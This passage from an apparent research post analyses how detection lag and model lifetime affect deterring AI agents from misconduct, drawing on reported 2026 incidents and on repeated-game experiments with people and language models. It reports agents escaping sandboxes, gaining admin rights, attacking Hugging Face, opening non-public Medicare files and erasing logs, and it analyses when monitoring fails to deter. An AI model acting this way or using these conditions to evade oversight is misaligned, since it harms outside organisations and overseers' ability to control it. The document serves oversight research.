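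The number of participants creates a separate problem for deterrence. Suppose the overseer will shut down every run once it discovers any agent's misconduct, and each misbehaving agent adds a discovery rate of r. If n others are already misbehaving, one more agent has reason to hold back only if

kr ≥ g(λ + nr).

The others' misconduct has the same effect as false alarms, because it can end this agent's run whatever this agent does. The condition can hold only if n is less than k/g. In the running example k/g is a quarter, so a single other offender makes deterrence impossible. One agent gave a similar reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. An overseer avoids the problem by stopping each agent only for its own misconduct, but that requires tracing the misconduct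 to the right instance.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, since they hadn't discussed their budgets all ending at the same time. The end was sudden for these agents, even though they could see how much budget they had left.

### What a short horizon means for different goals

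Redwood Research uses the term *fitness-seekers* for AIs that want to do well by the standards of training, for example by getting a high reward. Some care only about the reward for the current task, or even for the current action, so threatening to remove them next week or promising to keep them in service has no effect. An overseer has to influence them through the reward they expect now.

A reward-seeking instance that lasts only minutes to days is hard to deter but in some ways easier to catch. It can't wait for a better opportunity, and may not care whether anyone discovers its misconduct later. It would also report another instance if it were rewarded for it. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting the misconduct, and none that did. That doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because nobody had offered them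 a reward for reporting.

An agent at the opposite extreme has a long-term goal in the world that all its instances share. The end of a session doesn't make it impatient, since other instances can continue the work. It can behave well throughout a one-hour run and leave misconduct to an instance with a better chance of success. An overseer can learn little about this agent from the 15-minute limit. Ending one session takes away almost nothing it values, so a fast monitor may prevent a particular act without deterring the next attempt.

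Between these extremes, Redwood Research describes an AI that wants its own patterns of thought to do the work throughout deployment. It might hide another instance's misconduct as well as its own, because discovery could lead the developer to withdraw or retrain the whole model. The relevant lifetime for this AI is the version's, so the 100-day limit for a version that values being run would apply even if each instance lasted only an hour.

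## Misconduct discovered after newer versions were out

In the running example, oversight deters a version that values being run at all as long as detection takes no more than 100 days on average. For a version that values being the default, the limit is 15 days. In the three 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI with the clearest dates, discovery took between one week and nearly four months.

### Dates of the incidents

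The earliest of these cases dates from April, when a Claude model that Anthropic was testing broke into a real organisation's systems while looking for a simulated target. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it made public on 30 July. Anthropic gives no exact day in April, so the first incident went undiscovered for between 85 and 114 days. The later ones may have been found sooner after they happened, since OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary,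 places the three between April and July.

Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models, so the April case probably involved it. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July, the day it identified the incidents. By then, removal would not have penalized a version whose only goal was to be the default. It would still have penalized a version whose goal was to be run. Opus 4.7 had launched on 16 April, and Anthropic usually keeps a version for at least a year, so removal on 24 July would have shortened its expected availability by at least 266 days.

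On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline that draws on government documents, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 55 days later. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) gives OpenAI's own date of mid-August. Australia's prime minister made the breach public on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The agent ran on an unreleased model, so no public release had superseded it.

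OpenAI was much quicker to trace the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and it made the link public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). An unreleased research model did most of the damage. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was probably still OpenAI's newest main release, because the report of 26 August calls Astra "our next model".

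A fourth case has a longer but less certain lag. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a test in October 2025 in which an OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes what looks like the same case and says OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026.

The last two columns of the table give exp(−D/L), the weight a version puts on a payoff at the moment of discovery. One column sets L to 400 days, which is how long Anthropic has recently kept versions in service, and the other sets it to 60 days, the time between its releases.

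| Case | Conduct | Developer learned | Public disclosure | Lag, D | Weight, L = 400 days | Weight, L = 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest Anthropic breach | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 days | 0.75–0.81 | 0.15–0.24 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 55 days | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 7–9 days | 0.98 | 0.86–0.89 |
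| Upload for a citation | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 (probably) | 16 September 2026 | 206–236 days | 0.55–0.60 | 0.02–0.03 |

### Comparing the lags with the limits

In the running example, a weight of 0.80 is roughly the break-even point for deterrence. Suppose discovery always takes exactly 90 days and the version's expected life is 400 days. On average, 80.6 of those days come before discovery and 319.4 after it. By misbehaving, the version gains 4 units a day before discovery, or about 322 in all, and loses 1 unit a day afterwards, or about 319, so it comes out slightly ahead.

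With an expected life of 60 days, the same lag gives a weight of 0.22. About 47 of those days fall before discovery and 13 after it, so misconduct yields about 186 units and loses about 13.

On the 400-day clock, the Hugging Face and Medicare lags are within the 100-day limit. Anthropic's earliest case is within it only if the breach happened on or after 15 April, and the citation case exceeds it by more than 100 days. On the 60-day clock, only the Hugging Face lag is short enough. But the limit applies to the average lag, and four cases from two developers are too few to estimate that average with any confidence.

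Neither clock fits OpenAI's unreleased models well, because they had no announced retirement date and no public position to lose. The formula can still show how long they would have needed to last for deterrence to work. In the running example, expected life must be at least four times the lag, or 28–36 days for the Hugging Face attack and 220 days for the Medicare access. An internal research checkpoint could easily last a month but may well not last seven months.

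### Discovery without consequences

In the model, the overseer penalizes misconduct as soon as they discover it. OpenAI staff noticed related misconduct several times before July, but the agents kept most of their access.

On 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents first escaped to the internet through the company's package server, which supplies them with software. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server, and an alert the next day led staff to the evaluation responsible. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

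Detection was therefore fast in both cases, but the response was slow. Measured from the first escape to 20 July, when OpenAI began shutting down the evaluations, the lag is 55 days instead of 7 to 9. For the Hugging Face attack alone, the lag until 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model, is 12 to 14 days, just within the 15-day limit.

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials after their activity crashed it. It started using a rebuilt server the next day and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. If an overseer restores trust after two days on average, the repeated game's condition for deterrence becomes much stricter, because the agent loses only two days of good standing each time it is caught. For a version with a 400-day life, the longest lag that still allows deterrence falls from 100 days to about 12 hours.

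Outsiders can respond only after the developer tells them or they find out for themselves. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. If the penalty had depended on the Australian government, the lag would have been about 85 days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had published the story.

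### Why the true lags may be longer

The table leaves out undiscovered misconduct, which biases the average lag downward, just as leaving out active versions biased the average lifetime downward. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, so OpenAI can't find older misconduct through this review.

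The number of undiscovered cases could be large. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents and is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins by its models.

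The three main discoveries were also linked. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, and its announcement and records helped OpenAI identify the source. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's search of older runs found the Medicare access. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other two discoveries might have come much later.

Public cases also overrepresent slow detection, because a monitor that blocks an agent within seconds rarely produces an incident worth publishing. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes OpenAI's warning that its published cases don't show how often misalignment occurs. They don't show the average detection lag either. The opposite bias, which makes detection lags look shorter than they are, probably matters more for the misconduct that deterrence is meant to prevent, because an agent that fears a penalty has a reason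 to hide what it does.

Most of the dates come from the developers. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their review doesn't confirm the earlier warnings or the response afterwards.

Nothing in these accounts shows that the agents considered their own replacement. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and regards the incidents mainly as failures of its testing arrangements. Mythos 5 convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation. The prospect of a penalty, however swift, won't deter a model that doesn't think it is doing anything forbidden.

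Opus 4.7 is a harder case because in all four runs it recognised that the target was real and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is more a mistake about the rules than a calculation about penalties. The internal research model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, although nobody was monitoring the run live. Its restraint therefore probably came from training, and fear of discovery may have played no part.

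### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It said it would expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its outside evaluation partners more rigorously. It acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. The monitoring used to focus on the company's internal coding agents, but OpenAI now aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools, including training and evaluations. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags something. For the most severe alerts, staff on call around the clock should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

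If OpenAI met both targets, it would pause severe misconduct within about an hour of the flag. In the running example, an average lag of one hour is short enough for an agent with an expected life of four hours. But both targets are measured from the flag, which may come long after the misconduct began. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records, and a monitor that relies on those records could miss the misconduct altogether.

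On 27 June, staff mistakenly let the evaluation continue after a genuine alert. Under the new pausing rule, they would need positive evidence that a severe alert was false before letting a run continue. The rule will also pause more runs in which no misconduct occurred.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and improving its methods. A better test would be how soon the system catches a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen before.

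The company has also set targets for telling the public, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists as six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and the Medicare breach might have counted as one. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it would now notify affected parties immediately.

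### Faster detection or slower releases

In the condition D/L ≤ k/g, halving the detection lag does as much as doubling the expected life. Developers seem to have far more room to shorten the lag. Anthropic needed only two days to search 141,006 test runs and find the incidents, some of which were three months old. If it had repeated that review weekly, it would have found a breach after five or six days on average, fast enough to deter even a version that valued only being the default. With a 100-day lag, deterring that version would have required 400 days between Opus releases instead of 60.

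Slowing releases is also hard for one company alone, because its customers can switch to a rival's newer model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed deliberately slowing frontier AI development. The Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported the proposal, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump resisted it. A developer can review its own logs without anyone else's agreement. It can also keep older versions in service longer without slowing releases, but this lengthens only the 400-day clock.

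OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on its search through past records, using about 7,000 specialised processors. At that rate, a year would cost over $180 million. Much of this money goes to clearing a backlog, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of routine monitoring, but it suggests that checking everything promptly isn't cheap.

Several of the 2026 incidents look more like single acts than ongoing misconduct, and for such acts a longer life deters more than faster detection does. With a 400-day life (L) and the 55-day Medicare lag (D), the expected loss, kL · L/(L + D), is about 352 units. Halving the lag raises it to 374, and doubling the life raises it to 749. For any life and lag, doubling the life gives twice the expected loss that halving the lag does.

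Even immediate discovery would raise the loss to only 400 units, but faster monitoring can still help if it stops the agent before the break-in succeeds. OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face attack is about this kind of prevention, which works equally well no matter how soon the agent expects to be replaced.

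## People and language models in games that end at random

The incidents of 2026 can't show whether an AI behaves worse when it has less time left, because nobody varied how long the agents expected to run. In a repeated game, experimenters can change the chance of another round and leave everything else the same. People cooperate more when that chance is higher, although many defect even where cooperation could in theory last. In a 2025 experiment with language models, one model almost stopped cooperating when each match was likely to end after a single round, while another cooperated more.

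### Random endings and fixed endings

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas against each other through computers. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The continuation probability was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so a game lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, each game had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, which the students knew in advance. Students were paid for their points and earned about $19 on average.

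Dal Bó included the fixed-length games to test whether people cooperate more simply because they expect more rounds. If that were the whole explanation, students would cooperate equally often in the first round of a game that lasts four rounds on average and one that lasts exactly four. If the threat of retaliation matters, they should cooperate more when the end is random, because a known last round weakens the threat. The table leaves out the first three games under each rule, when many students were still learning.

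| Rounds (average or exact) | Round | Cooperation, random ending | Cooperation, fixed ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | First | 31% | 13% |
| 2 | Second | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | First | 46% | 35% |
| 4 | Fourth | 35% | 11% |

From the first round on, the students cooperated more in games with a random ending than in games with a fixed one, and the gap widened as the fixed games neared their end. Over all rounds, they cooperated in about 9% of decisions when the continuation probability was 0, 27% when it was 1/2 and 37% when it was 3/4.

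The fixed-length games resemble the situation of a model version with an announced retirement date. By the last of four rounds, cooperation had fallen to about the level of a one-round game. With practice, the students moved toward the backward-induction prediction of no cooperation in any round, but they did not reach it. Over all rounds of the four-round games, cooperation fell from 32% in a student's first game to 21% in the tenth.

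Dal Bó also tested whether conduct follows the threshold itself, by using two slightly different payoff tables. In the notation of the oversight game, both have T = 100 and S = 10, where S is the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects. One table has R = 65 and P = 35, and the other has R = 75 and P = 45. The formula (T − R)/(T − P) gives a threshold of 0.54 when R is 65 and 0.45 when R is 75. At a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only when R is 75. Both players cooperated in 18.83% of rounds in that case and in 3.17% when R was 65. (The paper's introduction puts the lower figure at under 3%, but its results give 3.17%.)

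When R is 65, players can also sustain an equilibrium in which they take turns defecting, but few seem to have found it. One player cooperated and the other defected in 29% of rounds, compared with 26% when R was 75, a difference that could be due to chance. Dal Bó suggests that students can see fairly easily whether joint cooperation is worth keeping up, while taking turns requires more strategic sophistication and is hard to arrange without talking.

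### The effect of experience

Two early experiments by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found weaker effects. In the 1978 experiment, increasing the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 raised first-round cooperation from 19% to 36%. In the 1983 experiment, cooperation rose from 18% at 0.105 to 37% at 0.5, then fell to 29% at 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out that participants in these experiments played only one repeated game per treatment, against a programmed opponent.

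Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 15 later papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They use these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round under the 1978 payoffs, depending on how many repeated games those people had played.

| Repeated game | Continuation probability 0.105 | Continuation probability 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
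| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

Most participants already understood how long the games would last. According to the survey, when Dal Bó asked students to estimate the length, they guessed an average of 1.96 rounds at a continuation probability of 1/2 and 3.81 at 3/4. The correct answers are 2 and 4. Participants seem instead to have learned what other players do. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were probably now playing someone else. If the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five, the likelihood rose by another 6 points.

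The order of the games also affected cooperation. In Dal Bó's experiment, students facing a 1/2 chance of another round cooperated in 38% of decisions if they had just played games with a 3/4 chance, but in only 15% if they had just played one-round games.

People appear to cooperate mostly for strategic reasons. The survey describes an experiment by Reuben and Suetens (2012) in which players could make one choice if the current round was the last and another if it wasn't. They defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they learned that the other player was cooperating. Other studies found no correlation between cooperation in repeated games and generosity or trust in other games, as long as cooperation could be an equilibrium.

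### The risk-dominance threshold

A player can be patient enough to sustain cooperation under the folk theorem and still have good reason to defect. The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) assumes that the other player will cooperate until somebody defects. It doesn't include S, the payoff a cooperator gets in the first round if the other player defects from the start.

*Risk dominance* takes this danger into account. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1988, and economists usually apply it to repeated games by considering only two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting. Cooperation is risk dominant if a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy would earn at least as much on average from grim trigger as from always defecting.

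Against another grim-trigger player, grim trigger earns R/(1 − δ), and always defecting earns T + δP/(1 − δ). Against a player who always defects, grim trigger earns S + δP/(1 − δ), and always defecting earns P/(1 − δ). Adding the two cases for each strategy and cancelling the common term leaves

R/(1 − δ) + S ≥ T + P/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested both thresholds on 266 students at New York University, who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48. For R = 40, the folk-theorem threshold is (50 − 40)/(50 − 25), or 0.40, and the risk-dominance threshold is 1 − 15/38, or 0.61.

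These thresholds correspond to average game lengths of 1.7 and 2.5 rounds. A continuation probability of 1/2 gives two rounds on average, which is enough for an equilibrium with cooperation but not for risk dominance. A probability of 3/4 gives four rounds, which is enough for both. The table shows cooperation in the first round, averaged over all games.

| R | Folk-theorem threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation at 1/2 | Cooperation at 3/4 |
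|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

The differences in cooperation grew as players gained experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the cooperation rate fell from 29% in the earliest games to 6% after more than 110 rounds of play. It fell from 31% to 22% where the continuation probability lay between the two thresholds, and rose from 47% to 71% where cooperation was risk dominant. Passing the folk-theorem threshold alone therefore did little to keep experienced players cooperating.

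A player who is more optimistic than 50:50 can have reason to cooperate below the risk-dominance threshold. With R = 40 and a continuation probability of 1/2, grim trigger is the better choice if the player thinks the other is at least 72% likely to be cooperative. At 3/4, 27% is enough. When the game is expected to last longer, the loss from mistakenly trusting the other player at the start is smaller relative to the gain from successful cooperation, so a player needs less confidence to try it.

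Risk dominance isn't sufficient for cooperation either. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, people cooperated less in the last game than in the first. In the survey's pooled data, at a continuation probability of 7/8, people cooperated in 86% of first rounds with one payoff table and in 30% and 35% with two others, although cooperation was risk dominant in all three. On average, though, people cooperated much more often when cooperation was risk dominant. In their seventh repeated game, they cooperated in 56% of first rounds when it was and in 16% when it was not.

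The folk-theorem threshold seems to have some effect of its own. In Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, R − P was 30 and T − S was 90 in both payoff tables, so both had a risk-dominance threshold of 2/3. A continuation probability of 1/2 is below that threshold, but mutual cooperation was still about six times as common under the payoff table where it could be an equilibrium. At 3/4, cooperation was risk dominant under both tables, but both players cooperated in only 21% to 26% of rounds.

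The same kind of doubt would tighten the limit on detection lags. Suppose a version thinks it equally likely that the overseer will reward good conduct with trust or withhold trust regardless. Let ℓ be what the version loses per unit of time by complying without being trusted, and suppose it takes as long on average to find out that trust isn't coming as the overseer takes to discover misconduct. Compliance then pays only if

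D/L ≤ k/(g + ℓ).

In the running example, with ℓ equal to the stake of 1, the longest tolerable lag falls from a quarter of the expected remaining life to a fifth. For a version with an expected life of 400 days, that is 80 days instead of 100. If ℓ is as large as the temptation of 4, the longest tolerable lag is 50 days. Real overseers can tolerate longer lags because they usually give a version work and permissions first, and the version can see that it has them, whereas the students had to choose at the same moment as their partners.

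### Random endings compared with shrinking payoffs

A random ending and ordinary discounting should give a risk-neutral player the same incentives, but people may not treat them alike. To test this, Fréchette and Yuksel had 192 students play with a discount factor of 0.75 under four rules.

Under the standard rule, each round had a 25% chance of being the last. Under the discounting rule, the students played four guaranteed rounds with payoffs that shrank by a quarter each round, and after that each round had a 25% chance of being the last. Under the block rule, payoffs did not shrink, but the students played in blocks of four rounds and learned only at the end of each block whether the game had already stopped. Rounds after the stop didn't count. The final-choice rule also had four rounds with shrinking payoffs, but then ended with a single choice between grim trigger and always defecting,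 with payoffs that represented the rest of an endless game.

All students first played 12 games in which mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium at 0.75, and then six in which it could not.

| Rule | Average rounds played | First-round cooperation, equilibrium possible | First-round cooperation, equilibrium impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random ending | 4.5 | 75% | 20% |
| Discounting, then random ending | 7.5 | 53% | 25% |
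| Random ending in blocks | 6.1 | 61% | 18% |
| Discounting, then final choice | 5 | 68% | 18% |

Under every rule, students cooperated much less when mutual cooperation could not last in theory. But they cooperated 22 percentage points more under the standard random ending than under discounting followed by a random ending, although the discount factor was the same. Both cooperation and defection can be equilibria under either rule, so this difference is consistent with the proof of equivalence. It shows that people can choose differently among the same equilibria in different situations.

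The shrinking payoffs probably don't fully explain the lower cooperation, because cooperation was also lower under the block rule, where payoffs did not shrink. Under both rules, people played more rounds than under the standard rule. Fréchette and Yuksel's estimates of the students' strategies suggest that when people expect longer games with the same discount factor, more of them always defect and fewer use grim trigger. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were only three sessions per rule.

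*How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?* (2021) reports a different result. In its experiment on money, three ways of creating an endless horizon produced similar behaviour. So people sometimes respond the same way to random endings and discounting, but an experimenter can't assume they will.

The final-choice rule also shows why a high rate of cooperation is weak evidence of deterrence. By games 10 to 12, students' final choices no longer depended on how the first round had gone, so students weren't using them to punish earlier defection. Cooperation in the first round still averaged 68%. An overseer can also wrongly credit a model's good behavior to a threat that the model isn't responding to.

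### Language models at three termination probabilities

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each tournament had five phases. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten programmed strategies. The programmed strategies included grim trigger and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In each phase, every player met every other, for 276 matches. After each phase, strategies with above-average scores could gain copies and weak ones could lose them.

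Before every move, the model received a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs, the moves so far in that match, the probability that the match would end after the round, and an instruction to maximise its total score. The payoffs were the textbook values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give a folk-theorem threshold of 0.5 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.6. Termination probabilities of 10% and 25% give continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, which are above both thresholds, so cooperation can be sensible. A termination probability of 75% gives a continuation probability of 0.25, well below both thresholds, so a player trying to maximise its score should defect.

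| Model | Cooperation at 10% termination | At 25% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did roughly what the theory recommends. Its cooperation collapsed when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, and hostile opponents can't explain this. Those matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were first moves, when a model knows nothing about its opponent. Gemini also had no memory of earlier matches. Its first-move prompt differed from those in the other tournaments only in the stated probability of ending.

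GPT-4o mini moved in the opposite direction. When the match had a 75% chance of ending, Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as unconditional cooperation, which is somewhat overstated. The model made only 194 decisions in that condition, because it had died out by the third phase. In five of them it retaliated against an opponent that had just defected, and it forgave such defections only about one time in six. But the high chance that the match was about to end didn't make it defect.

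That distinction matters for oversight because deterrence requires a model to respond to what it may lose later, whereas a model that retaliates is responding to the past. Even so, neither model was as short-sighted as the agent in Kang's analysis, which always chooses the best immediate response and would have defected at all three termination probabilities.

The two older models also differed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation rate barely changed when the termination probability rose from 10% to 25%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell by 16 percentage points, although mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium at both probabilities. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the seventh tournament, where the termination probability was 10%. It cooperated in 96% of its moves, but because it was tested at only one probability, we can't tell whether it was responding to the expected length of the game.

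This result covers a few small models, and their developers have released several generations since. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies gained or lost copies, so small differences between the rates mean little. The gap between 2% and 96% is too large to dismiss for these reasons. It shows that two models with the same prompt can respond to a shorter horizon in opposite directions, but it doesn't show how a current model from either company would respond.

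### Reasoning or recall

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the horizon instead of repeating what they had read. The matches had random lengths, and some of the opponents were other language models, so no model could have learned from published results which strategy would win. This is a fair point about the tournament as a whole. But a model could know, without foreseeing the winner, that defection is the standard advice for a game that is nearly over, because the prisoner's dilemma is among the most discussed games in the literature and the tournament used the usual payoffs.

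The models' written explanations are some evidence that they reasoned about the horizon. Two language models classified a sample of about 3,200 of the nearly 32,000 explanations. Counting only the cases where the two classifiers agreed, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations at 75%, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. At 25%, the Gemini models cooperated in 63% of the moves where they mentioned the horizon and in 82% of those where they didn't. This pattern would appear if a model weighed the horizon before choosing, but also if it chose to defect first and then wrote a plausible reason.

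The models also sometimes mention the horizon in their explanations but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, a Gemini model decided to defect because the game might end soon and it should collect points in the short term. Its opponent was playing generous tit for tat, which responds to a defection with cooperation 10% of the time. If Gemini had also defected in the previous round, returning to cooperation would have earned it about 9.3 points on average over the rest of the match, compared with about 5.6 for defecting throughout.

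GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake at 75%. One of its explanations included the 75% chance that the game would end, but justified cooperating because this could build trust if the game continued. The mistake evidently didn't come from a lack of information. Training may have biased the model towards cooperative answers strongly enough to outweigh the instruction to maximise its score, though the tournaments don't test this possibility.

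Payne and Alloui-Cros gave all models identical prompts, so wording alone can't account for the contrast between Gemini and GPT-4o mini, but it could still affect how strongly each responds. Describing the same payoffs as a business contract, or not asking for the highest score, might change both models' rates.

### From a game that ends to a model that is replaced

In all of these experiments, the player continues to exist after the game ends. The students play another game and then collect their money, and the same model weights start another match. This does not change the calculation of expected points for a player that cares only about its points in the current match. But a model that cares about anything else may consider its own replacement important even if it considers the end of a match trivial. Only tests that tell a model it will be replaced address this possibility directly.

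It is also unclear how much the points mattered to the models. Students could spend their earnings, while the models were only instructed to score highly. Gemini's result is therefore good evidence that a language model asked to maximise a score can recognise when a short horizon gives defection the higher score, and act on that. It is much weaker evidence that a deployed model would protect its future permissions without such an instruction.

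The games also leave out the detection lag. Players saw each other's moves immediately, unlike the developers in the 2026 incidents. A model that cooperates when retaliation comes in the next round might not if retaliation is delayed until the next quarter.

The experimenters also told every player the chance of another round, which a developer rarely does. Dal Bó and Fréchette note in their survey that even in the laboratory people may not quite believe the stated number, if only because the server could crash. They therefore trust comparisons between treatments more than results that depend on the exact probability. For AI, too, the finding that cooperation rises with the chance of continuing is more likely to carry over than a particular figure such as 0.61.

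Human players, at least, don't all switch from defecting to cooperating at the deterrence threshold. Many defect well above it, and some cooperate below it. If an AI's behaviour is as uneven as people's, an overseer who shortens the detection lag only until compliance is slightly better for the AI than defection should expect little benefit.

With language models, a developer would have to check each version, since GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were close to each other at 10% but almost as far apart as possible at 75%. A useful test would replace the prisoner's dilemma with an unfamiliar task and vary only the stated chance that the work will continue. It should include several values between 0.25 and 0.75, because both thresholds for the tournaments' payoffs lie in that range and the tournaments tested no values there. If the version's conduct changed near a threshold, and the point of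 change shifted with the payoffs, the version would probably be weighing what it stood to lose.

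## What a version still has at stake after it is replaced

A version may value things that happen after its replacement, although the running example assumes that it doesn't, and therefore that it loses nothing if an overseer discovers its misconduct later. A developer could store a retired version's weights and run them again, or spend money on something the version valued. If the developer did either only for versions that had behaved well, a version could still have a lot to lose on its last day in service.

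### The condition with value after replacement

Let W be how much more a clean record is worth to the version at replacement than a known bad one. W is measured in days of stake, so a version with W = 100 would give up 100 days of good standing to leave service with a clean record instead of a bad one. Let κ be the chance that misconduct still undiscovered at replacement is discovered later and the version then loses W.

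Set the value of a bad record to zero. With no pure time preference, a complying version earns its stake until replacement and then has a clean record, which together are worth kL + W. A misbehaving version earns k + g until discovery or replacement, whichever comes first. If replacement comes first, it keeps W with probability 1 − κ. Its future is worth

(k + g)/(λ + q) + (1 − κ)W · λ/(λ + q).

Compliance pays if kL + W is at least this much. Multiplying both sides by λ + q, cancelling the terms that appear on both, and writing λ as 1/L and q as 1/D gives

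kL/D + W/D + κW/L ≥ g.

When W = 0, this reduces to the old condition. The term W/D appears because a version discovered during service now loses its clean record as well as its remaining stake. The term κW/L comes from discovery after replacement.

A version that cares about being the default might have an expected life of 60 days, while its overseer needs 90 days to discover misconduct, about as long as Anthropic took in its earliest breach. The first term is then only 0.67, while the temptation is 4. The version complies only if W is at least 120 days' stake when later discovery is certain (κ = 1), or 300 days' stake when it is impossible (κ = 0). Even 120 days' stake is twice what the version can expect to earn in the rest of its service.

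The table shows how the required W changes with the expected life when the detection lag stays at 90 days.

| Expected life | W needed, κ = 1 | W needed, κ = 0.5 | W needed, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 35 | 64 | 350 |
| 60 days | 120 | 171 | 300 |
| 110 days | 138 | 177 | 250 |
| 200 days | 110 | 131 | 160 |
| 400 days | None | None | None |

If nobody reviews a version's conduct after it is replaced, a shorter life always makes deterrence harder. If somebody is certain to find the misconduct eventually, the required W is highest at an expected life of about 110 days and falls as lives get shorter than that, because a version with ten days left can't gain much from misconduct before it is held accountable.

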